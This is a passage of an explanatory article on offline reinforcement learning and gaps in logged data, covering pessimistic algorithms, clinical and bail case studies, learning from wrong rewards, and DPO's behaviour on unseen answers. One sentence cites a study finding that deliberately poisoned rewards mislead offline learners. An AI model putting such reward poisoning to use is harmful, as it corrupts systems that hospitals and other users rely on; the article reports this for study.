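The more common solution is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that if you use any value function in the class to calculate the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, the resulting function is also in the class. This assumption is awkward because a larger class can violate it more than a smaller one, so a bigger neural network doesn't necessarily help. Jiang and Xie note that without it, a standard method of fitting values step by step can diverge even with unlimited data and a class that has only one adjustable number and contains the correct value function.

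Che's survey includes the following cases. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs only a moderate number of records, however many situations there are.

| Assumption about values | What the log covers | Form of the log | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class contains every policy's true value | Every feature | Any | No |
| Class contains every policy's true value | Every policy | Separate steps | No |
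| Every policy's value is linear in known features | Every policy | Whole histories | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | Every policy | Any | Yes |
| Rewards and transitions are linear in known features | One good policy | Whole histories | Yes |

The conditions in the first row are enough for ordinary regression, but in offline reinforcement learning errors can multiply from step to step. With 10 features and 20 steps, the minimum number of records is proportional to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. It was still unknown in 2025 whether it is enough to have whole histories that cover one good policy and a class that contains every policy's true value. Che suspects that it is.

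### What practical algorithms keep

Engineers who use neural networks can seldom show that any of these conditions hold. Their algorithms are still designed to avoid actions that have little data, but they usually lack the guarantee.

Many offline learning algorithms use a policy constraint, which penalizes the learned policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the logging policy. The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which Jiang and Xie consider a weak restraint. If the learned policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions, the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million, but its natural logarithm is only about 14. A policy constraint can also be too strict, because a policy that differs from the logging policy at every step may still lead to situations and actions that are well covered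 in the data.

Other algorithms penalize the values themselves. Clipped double Q-learning trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. If they estimate 0.9 and 0.5, it uses 0.5, which is their average minus half their difference. This works like a penalty for uncertainty as long as the estimates differ where records are scarce. If both networks overestimate an action by the same amount, there is no penalty. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimated values of selected actions during training while fitting the records. Che points out that conservative Q-learning doesn't keep its estimates within a range of likely error, as the methods with guarantees do, so the penalty may push them far from the true values.

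Pessimistic value iteration can also use a neural network in place of linear regression, but it is hard to find a penalty that reliably covers the network's errors. A common shortcut is to treat the network's last layer as fixed features and calculate the penalty from those. The proof then no longer applies, because the network learned the features from the same data.

Engineers also have to choose the size of the penalty. In ordinary prediction, they compare settings on data held back from training. Here, they would have to estimate the values of new policies from the same kind of log, using methods that have settings of their own. Jiang and Xie show that even with good coverage and only two candidate value functions, one of them exactly right, the standard methods can't identify the right one without further assumptions.

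## How have gaps in records misled systems for hospitals and courts?

Doctors and judges act for reasons, so the gaps in their records are rarely random. Doctors send the patients they worry about most to intensive care, and the records show very little about how those patients would have done at home. Judges jail the defendants they consider riskiest, so nobody finds out whether those people would have returned to court. A system trained on such records can pass the usual accuracy tests and still give dangerous advice.

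### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

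The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying matched the records. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The records lacked patients with asthma who got ordinary care at home, but a hospital following the rule would treat asthma patients that way.

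Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Of the 980 who go to intensive care, 49 die, and of the 20 who don't, 5 die. Their overall death rate is 5.4%, compared with about 11% for all patients in the real dataset, so they look safer than average. But the death rate among those who don't get intensive care is 25%. The program predicts who will die under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know who would die without that care.

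Testing the program on held-back records wouldn't expose the problem. The patients in those records got the same care as the patients in the training records, so the asthma rule makes the predictions more accurate. Adding the treatment to the model would make the gap visible, but the estimate for patients at home would then depend on 20 people.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern and had no good way to see what else they had learned. For instance, the networks might have learned to rate pregnant women as low risk if they too had received aggressive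 treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single number that the researchers could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and new colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a model that adds up separate risk scores for each measurement and for a few pairs of measurements, so that a doctor can check every score on a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned two patterns that the original project had not noticed. It gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain, probably for reasons similar to those behind the asthma pattern.

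A doctor can delete the asthma score or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which is also wrong. To change it, someone must decide how much risk asthma adds without intensive care, and the records contain little evidence about that. Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not work either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related measurements such as wheezing.

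The graph for heart rate showed a different kind of gap. Hospital staff had entered 0 for 91% of patients, either because they hadn't measured the rate or because they had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model still produced a score for that range, but Caruana and colleagues write that they don't know what risk they would want it to predict there.

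### Bail and selective labels

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The records therefore lack cases in which the kinds of defendants whom judges jail were released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail to illustrate what can go wrong when earlier human decisions determine which cases have a label, the outcome a model learns to predict. Suppose judges release young defendants only when their families come to court, nobody records who came, and most of those released return for trial. A model trained on these records would rate young defendants in general as safe and might recommend releasing those with no family support.

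In that example, the judges know something that the records leave out. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail even when the records contain everything relevant that the judges know. For example, they fail when every judge jails people with a certain criminal history, because the records then contain no outcomes for releasing such people. The paper suggests using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing labels. The model then copies the judges' decisions about those defendants, which is sensible only if the judges are right about them.

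Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the gap in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. Judges who work in the same courthouse at similar times see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for the kinds of people a strict judge would have jailed.

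The table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. Each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants. The algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released and jails the 200 it ranks as riskiest. Of those 200, 100 missed court after the judge released them.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge's releases, reduced by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
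| Missed court | 180 | 112 | 80 |

The algorithm releases as many people as the strict judge does, with 32 fewer missed court dates. The lenient judge released everyone in the comparison, so the outcomes are known even for people the algorithm or the strict judge would jail.

The lenient judge's records also narrow the worst-case bounds. Based on the strict judge's records alone, releasing all 1,000 defendants would lead to between 112 and 412 missed court dates, because the 300 people that judge jailed might all have come to court or all have missed their dates. The lenient judge's records narrow the range to between 180 and 280, because that judge jailed only 100 people.

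In one of the study's simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. To reach those figures, the algorithm has to release some people whom the judges jailed, so the simulation relies on estimates of what those people would have done if released. The comparison between judges avoids such estimates, but it can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges do, so it can't show what would happen if a court released someone whom every judge would jail.

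The comparison also depends on lenient judges being about as good as strict ones at noticing things that don't appear in the records. If lenient judges were better at this, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. Judges may also have other aims, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home with young children, and an algorithm that reduces missed court dates could do worse on those aims.

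### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for better doses.

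The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, it chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. It was rewarded if the patient survived and penalized if not. The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest low-end estimate of its value, which is a form of pessimism. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

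Researchers estimated the value of a sepsis system's treatment at 84.5 and that of doctors' treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. These results are hard to believe. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, each extra survivor per hundred patients raises the average by 2 points. Ignoring discounting, a gain of 27.6 points would mean about 14 fewer deaths per hundred patients, but only about 16 per hundred died in the test hospitals. The system would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths by changing the doses of two ordinary treatments.

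The test data included few patients who needed blood-pressure support and received the dose the AI Clinician recommended. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system would have given them 30% of the time, so the doctors and the system both chose no vasopressor at least 53% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues report that the actual dose was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. Because that figure includes the times when both doses were zero, the doses were close with at least one above zero at most about 5% of the time. So when the system recommended a vasopressor, patients received a similar dose at most about one time in six.

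The evaluation also faced the curse of horizon. The 72 hours contained 18 steps, and the evaluation gave heavy weight only to patients whose doctors agreed with the system at almost all of them. If doctors agreed with a system 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 600 would match it throughout. In practice, the patients who match are likely to be those who needed no vasopressors, and they tend to survive.

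The method then divided by the total of the weights, which is the step that inflated the mixed policy's score in the earlier drug example. Komorowski and colleagues measured the uncertainty of their estimates by resampling the recorded patients 2,000 times, but resampling can't supply data on treatments that doctors didn't give.

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar exercise by Gottesman and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to find a sepsis treatment policy from the records of 3,855 patients. The effective sample size for evaluating that policy was only a few dozen. The AI Clinician was evaluated separately, on a test set about 20 times as large, but a larger set helps only if it includes more patients whose treatment followed the policy.

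Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the difference grew. Researchers call this comparison the U-curve method. It can make almost any moderate policy look good, because the sickest patients often receive extreme doses and often die whatever the dose. In a review, Smit and colleagues, including Komorowski, recommend avoiding the method because it ignores such differences between patients.

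Researchers at Imperial College London have since tried the system in "shadow mode", showing its advice to off-duty doctors. The next study, described in Imperial's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run it at the bedside in four intensive-care units with an estimated 64 participants. In early 2026 the registry still listed that study as not yet enrolling. It is meant to test whether the system can work in real time, in preparation for a large randomized trial that would measure patients' outcomes.

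### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system on the records of 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Because this system has only two options, compared with the AI Clinician's 25, doctors are much more likely to have made the choice it recommends.

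In a test on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, compared with the 31% who actually got it. It would also have started the drug when fewer organs were failing and at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). At least 5,698 patients who never received vasopressin would have been given it under the rule. The records contain few cases of early vasopressin for patients in relatively mild shock.

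Even when the doctors and the rule both chose vasopressin, the timing usually differed. Among 2,362 such patients, only 338, or 14%, started the drug in the hour the rule recommended.

The main analysis compared hours in which the doctors' decision matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. This approach uses far more of the data than looking only at patients whose doctors followed the rule throughout. Matching was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). But an hour also counts as a match if the rule didn't recommend starting vasopressin and the doctor didn't start it, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen to a patient whose doctors always followed the rule.

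The finding also depended on how the researchers set up the learning problem. When they had the system give slightly less weight to later outcomes, the reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, and when they weighted every part of the reward equally. The dependence on one-hour steps is a serious weakness because there is no medical reason to prefer them. A hidden cause could also explain the main result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. The records lacked some plausible candidates, such as how soon doctors had dealt with the source of the infection.

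The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test the study's rule for when to start vasopressin, so they don't refute it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

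Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Cleveland Clinic's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot that could supply some of the missing records. The pilot plans to assign 300 patients at random to early or usual timing, rather than leaving the choice to doctors' judgement, and was recruiting in March 2026. It defines timing by norepinephrine dose, so it wouldn't test the learned rule itself. Its first aim is to find out whether hospital software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different points.

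### How common is the problem?

Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 studies, published up to early 2023, that tried to estimate the effects of changing treatments in intensive care. Of these, 54 (68%) did not mention positivity, 5 mentioned it without checking it, and 20 reported some check for violations. By comparison, 25 (32%) did not mention the assumption that there are no hidden causes. Only seven studies covered both assumptions and a third, that a treatment has the same effect however a patient comes to receive it.

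The 31 studies that used reinforcement learning left such assumptions unstated more often than the 48 that used older statistical methods, even though stating them matters more in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning searches for new policies and can easily find one that doctors never followed, while a statistician usually picks the policies to compare in advance and can avoid those with little data. The evaluations were often weak too. Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real patients, 13 relied at least partly on the U-curve method, and 9 of those used no other evaluation.

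The 68% figure measures reporting, not how many results were wrong, because a study can ignore positivity and still have good coverage. The pneumonia, bail and sepsis cases show that a gap can mislead a system or make its evaluation unreliable, but they don't show how many results were wrong either. Researchers know about these cases because somebody looked closely. Those on the pneumonia project found the asthma problem only because one of their programs happened to produce readable rules. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports Caruana's view that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, which nobody recognized until the later model made them visible.

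Researchers would need a representative set of systems, and an experiment on each one to supply the missing outcomes, to estimate how often gaps in records mislead systems. Researchers still tend to introduce new systems without such experiments. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, using learning methods designed to stay close to the logged actions. They reported scores 60% to 77% higher than the doctors', but they calculated these scores from past records with the same weighting method that Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician.

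## Can deliberately narrow logs keep an offline agent safe?

Pessimistic methods give low values to anything the log doesn't cover, which discourages an agent (a system that acts in an environment) from going beyond it. If a log held only safe behaviour, an agent might learn to behave safely from it even with a badly chosen reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) makes the clearest case for this idea.

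### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the earlier experiments, should move forward quickly without falling over. Its true reward is a bonus for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort. Li and colleagues trained a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC on records of a mediocre controller. They then trained it again on the same movements after replacing the rewards in one of three ways:

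- zero for every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step
- the negative of the true reward, which makes it best to fall over at once

The recorded runs averaged 44 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. A system that copied those runs scored 53. ATAC scored 85 when trained with the true reward, 94 with zero rewards, and 92 with random or negated rewards. The recorded runs lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, but the robot stayed up for 998 after training on negated rewards.

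### Staying inside the data

Let c(s, a) be 0 if the log covers action a in situation s, and 1 if it doesn't. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint into it:

choose the policy with the highest total logged reward, subject to an expected total of c equal to 0.

The policy should therefore earn as much of the logged reward as it can while staying within the data, whether or not those rewards are correct. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct", although it results only from giving very low scores to anything the data doesn't cover. The constraint applies to all future steps, so unlike copying the log, it also rules out a well-recorded action that leads to situations missing from the data.

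They illustrate this with a robot on a five-by-five grid that has 20 moves to reach a key while avoiding lava. The reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava, and −0.01 for every other move until the robot reaches the key. The log contains 500 runs. In 100 of them the robot takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400 it touches the lava, and the recording ends at that point.

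A system that copies the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and scores 0.92, the highest possible score, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. With negated rewards, the lava is worth 1 and the key −1, and the calculation goes roughly as follows (ignoring the small penalties for thin data):

1. The key route has records for all 20 moves. It earns 0.01 for each of eight moves and loses 1 at the key, for a total of −0.92.
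2. The lava route earns slightly more than 1, but then the records stop, and the method gives whatever follows a fixed low value.
3. If that value is −3, the lava route totals about −2 and the robot goes to the key. If it is only −1, the lava route totals about 0 and the robot goes into the lava.

The worst total that can really occur under the negated rewards is −1, so the value assigned to anything the logs don't cover has to be below −1. Ordinary pessimistic value iteration stops at the lowest possible total, so Li and colleagues had to set the value lower.

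The result also depends on when the recordings ended. If the lava runs had continued for all 20 moves, both routes would have complete records, and the negated reward would send the robot into the lava.

### Positive data bias

A log helps in this way only if the policies that stay inside it are mostly good ones. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias and define it for a given set of rewards that might appear in the log. For each of those rewards, take every policy that comes within δ of solving the constrained problem. The log is 1/ε-positively biased if each of those policies satisfies

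value of the best policy − value of this policy ≤ ε + O(δ),

where the true reward determines both values and O(δ) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite and the logged reward makes no difference.

In the hospital, a policy that stays inside the data gives drug B to severe patients and either drug to mild ones. The best such policy is worth 0.76, and the worst, which gives A to all mild patients, is worth 0.68. So ε is 0.08 and the log is 12.5-positively biased, whatever rewards it contains. This assumes that B is the better drug for severe patients, which we can't confirm from the log.

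Positive bias often arises because people stop runs that are going badly, so the longer runs tend to be the better ones. Li and colleagues call this length bias. On their project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they note that engineers often reset a robot to save time when it is making no progress.

Expert data can also have a positive bias. If the best policy produced the whole log, an agent can stay inside the data only by following that policy. But a log of mostly good actions may have no positive bias. Suppose an expert takes a terrible action one time in a hundred. A system that copies the expert will rarely take that action, but one trained with a wrong reward may take it every time, because the log covers it.

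### The theorem

The main theorem has these conditions:

- The log covers everything the best policy would do.
- The logged rewards, right or wrong, lie between −1 and 1.
- The log is 1/ε-positively biased for those rewards.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must do nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward that matches the log inside the data, including rewards that are extremely low outside it.
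- Allowing a tiny chance of leaving the data can't produce a large gain in logged reward. This always holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ ε + O(ι),

and in a task with a fixed number of steps, its chance of ever reaching an unrecorded situation is at most ι. This number shrinks towards zero as the log grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

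According to the theorem, either a correct reward or a positively biased log is enough, as long as the log covers the best policy. The second guarantee also applies directly to safety. If the log contains only safe situations, and some policy can stay within them, the learned policy will almost always stay within them. The people or machines that produced the log needn't have been safe, because engineers can delete the unsafe parts afterwards.

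Li and colleagues prove that nine existing algorithms can be pessimistic enough. Their analysis leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data. This is a serious omission for neural networks, because training may fail to find such a policy even if one exists.

### What happened with 16,000 agents

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on 30 datasets, using five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and the related PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Another two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, are popular methods. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from recent events and a requested total reward.

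Half of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot records. The table gives ATAC's average scores on some of them. Walker2d is a two-legged robot, and halfcheetah is a running robot whose trials always last 1,000 steps. "Mixed" logs contain the varied attempts of a robot that was still learning.

| Log | Recorded runs | Copying | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
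|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 48 |
| Walker2d, mediocre | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 15 | 19 | 86 | 67 | 42 |
| Halfcheetah, mediocre | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 41 |
| Halfcheetah, mediocre and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 41 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 93 |

The effect is strong for hopper and walker2d when the logs come from a mediocre controller. In both tasks, a run ends when the robot falls, and longer runs tend to score higher. The effect is weaker on the mixed logs because they contain many different ways of staying up. Training with wrong rewards still beats copying on those logs, but hopper scores 24 to 53 points lower than with the true reward.

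Halfcheetah has no length bias. On the mediocre log, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than copying. On the log that combines mediocre and expert runs, they did much worse than copying, and the agent trained with the negated reward scored 41, the same as the mediocre controller's average. It had apparently learned to follow the mediocre controller, which the log covered as well as the expert. On the expert log, the choice of reward made little difference.

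The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does tasks such as pressing a button. Each log had 10 runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added. Li and colleagues tested the agents on goals that weren't in the logs. In the peg-insertion task, copying succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. In the task of picking an object out of a bin, copying succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC only 41%, even with the true reward.

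Li and colleagues had changed Meta-World so that a run ended with a marker when the arm reached its goal. The algorithms treat this marker as if the arm could stay at the goal forever, much like the robot at the key. Without the marker, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and the researchers note that the data then generally have no positive bias.

### Too little pessimism

Conservative Q-learning did badly with wrong rewards on four of the five walker2d logs. On the mediocre log, its score fell from 81 with the true reward to 2 with zero rewards. But the wrong reward may not have been the cause, because Li and colleagues had also deleted the final step of every run in which the robot fell. They deleted these steps because an agent could otherwise stay within the logged data by falling over.

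Li and colleagues also deleted the falls from the log while keeping the true reward, and this made two widely used algorithms less safe. Conservative Q-learning again scored 2, and its robot stayed up for 130 steps, compared with 991 when the falls were in the log. Implicit Q-learning dropped from 930 steps to 517, while ATAC and PSPI were almost unaffected. They suspect that training became unstable without the markers that end a run.

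The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the model has no pessimism and doesn't explicitly maximize reward.

Tuning helped even the good results. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings affecting the degree of pessimism, separately for each dataset and type of reward, and kept the one that performed best on the correct reward. Someone without the correct reward couldn't do that. The choice could also be unreliable. On one hopper log with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101 in the two trial runs used to pick the setting, but only 59 in the ten runs that followed.

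### Deleting the unsafe steps

Li and colleagues tested the safety claim on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots earn rewards for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary task rewards. An agent counted as safe if its average total cost per run was at most 34.29.

ATAC met that limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialized method for each task, trained on the complete data, including the deleted steps, met it on 7. Simple deletion did about as well as purpose-built methods, though each setting had only three training runs and the settings were chosen by their results in the simulator.

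The limit is generous, however. The filtered logs contained no steps that incurred a cost, so an agent that stayed inside the data should have had a cost near zero. The lowest average cost for either algorithm on any task was 17 per run, about half the limit, so the agents were regularly leaving the safe data even on the tasks they passed.

The worst failures were on the four "circle" tasks, in which a robot earns rewards for circling and incurs costs for crossing a boundary. Costs there were 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are hard to learn from safely, since the specialized methods struggled too. But on the easiest circle task, one of those methods had a cost of 0.69 times the limit, while ATAC's was 2.79 times the limit. Deleting the crossings leaves the robot's approach to the boundary in the log, and a neural network may not learn that the data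 end at the boundary.

Other researchers have had mixed results with safe data. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) found that training only on desirable runs gave high rewards with fairly low safety penalties, and that copying safe runs also produced safe policies. This supports removing bad examples but suggests that pessimism may not always be necessary.

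*FOSP* (2024) found nearly the opposite with an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then trains on those predictions. The algorithm became too aggressive and often violated the safety limits when most of its data was safe, and became too cautious when most was unsafe. According to the paper, the imbalance made the algorithm's predictions of danger inaccurate. An algorithm needs some examples of danger if it avoids danger by predicting it. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses such examples, learning partly from a small set of 50 runs labelled as undesirable.

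Deletion also requires knowing which steps are unsafe. In SafetyGymnasium, the simulator provides this information as a cost for every step. If the labels missed a hazard, it would stay in the log, and a pessimistic agent would treat it as safe. Deletion therefore replaces the problem of writing a good reward with that of labelling danger correctly. That may well be easier, since "stop when the robot falls" is simpler than a formula for walking well.

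### Tests on other data

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the test with the same three wrong rewards. It used implicit Q-learning on new Meta-World data from robots that were still learning and succeeded about half the time. Across eight tasks, success rates were 56% to 100% with the true reward, 0.2% to 26% with zero rewards, and at most 2.4% with negated rewards.

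On the drawer-opening task, the same algorithm with negated rewards had succeeded 52% of the time on the original narrow data but never on the new data. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' prediction that wrong rewards would do more harm on diverse data. The later researchers were also looking for datasets on which the reward matters, because they wanted to compare ways of learning rewards. They argue that D4RL is a poor test of those methods, since an agent can score well on it with a wrong reward.

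Two applied studies report similar patterns. In one, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), researchers reversed preference labels their system learned from, and performance fell substantially only when every label was wrong. They suggest pessimism as a possible reason and add that their goals were probably close to those of whoever produced the data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained cars to brake for pedestrians hidden from view. Very simple reward labels were enough in easy scenes, but harder scenes required more informative ones.

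None of these tests used errors designed to do damage. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) found that rewards chosen to mislead do much more harm than random or flipped ones.

### When the bias is the wrong one

Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias can also conflict with the user's intentions, and that even a correct reward won't then produce the right behaviour. They are particularly concerned about racial and gender bias, which relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct. If no judge ever releases people with a certain criminal history, as in the earlier bail example, a strongly pessimistic system will recommend jailing them, even if its designers add a large penalty for jailing people unnecessarily.

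The same property might let developers train a medical system without first harming patients to collect examples of bad treatment.

### The price of a wider log

Adding new kinds of behaviour to a log can only enlarge the set of policies that stay within it. The larger set may include a better policy than before, which would raise the best result an agent can achieve with the right reward, but it may also include a worse one, which would make a wrong reward more dangerous.

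Suppose the hospital's doctors begin giving drug A to some severe patients. If 90% of them recover, the recovery rate under the best covered policy rises from 0.76 to 0.82. If 10% recover, the rate under the worst covered policy falls from 0.68 to 0.58. A system with the right reward can use the new records to learn which drug is better, but a system with the negated reward would use them to choose the worse one.

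A similar tradeoff appears in the halfcheetah logs. Adding expert runs to the mediocre ones raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 51 to 92, but its score with the negated reward stayed at 41. The drop in score from using the wrong reward therefore grew from about 10 points to about 50.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring a log's bias before relying on it. An engineer would train agents on zero, random and negated rewards, score them by the true reward, and calculate

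estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest of the three scores).

If the best possible score is 100, this gives about 12 for ATAC on hopper's mediocre log and 1.7 on halfcheetah's combined log. The scores are easy to get from a simulator, but a hospital would have to estimate them from the same log or let the agents treat patients.

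## Do gaps in preference data limit language models in the same way?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on judgements of its answers. In one common method, each record holds a prompt, two answers and which of them a judge preferred. These records form a log in which the prompt is the situation, an answer is the action and the judge's choice is the outcome. Unlike a plain text corpus, this log includes outcomes, but it is full of gaps because it compares only two of the enormous number of possible answers to each prompt.

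Developers usually assume that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that judges choose with the probability

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, judges prefer it 73% of the time.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers fit a reward model, which predicts r for any answer. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. To keep it from drifting too far, training maximizes

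average reward − β × average of ln[q(y | x) / p(y | x)],

where p is the starting model, q is the model in training, and both averages are over answers that q writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how much it counts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the new answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation:

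1. The policy that maximizes the objective above is q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln[q(y | x) / p(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, this leaves

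loss = −ln σ(β ln[q(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[q(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)]).

Developers can calculate the loss from the log and the two models' probabilities. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability has to go to other answers. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1. The starting model gives the first two equally often and never gives the third. Judges prefer the first to the second 75% of the time.

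| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Best policy under the RLHF objective | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.562 |
| Another policy | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | 0.562 |

The last two policies both have the lowest possible loss, so DPO could end at either. The comparisons contain no information about whether the third answer is helpful, false or dangerous.

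Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a stricter counterexample, which requires the trained model's implied rewards to be nearly right for both compared answers. This rules out the last row of the table. But if each implied reward is too low by 0.1, the two answers together have probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the third answer gets the other 9.5%. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 has the same effect. Because the starting model never gives the third answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the trained model's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

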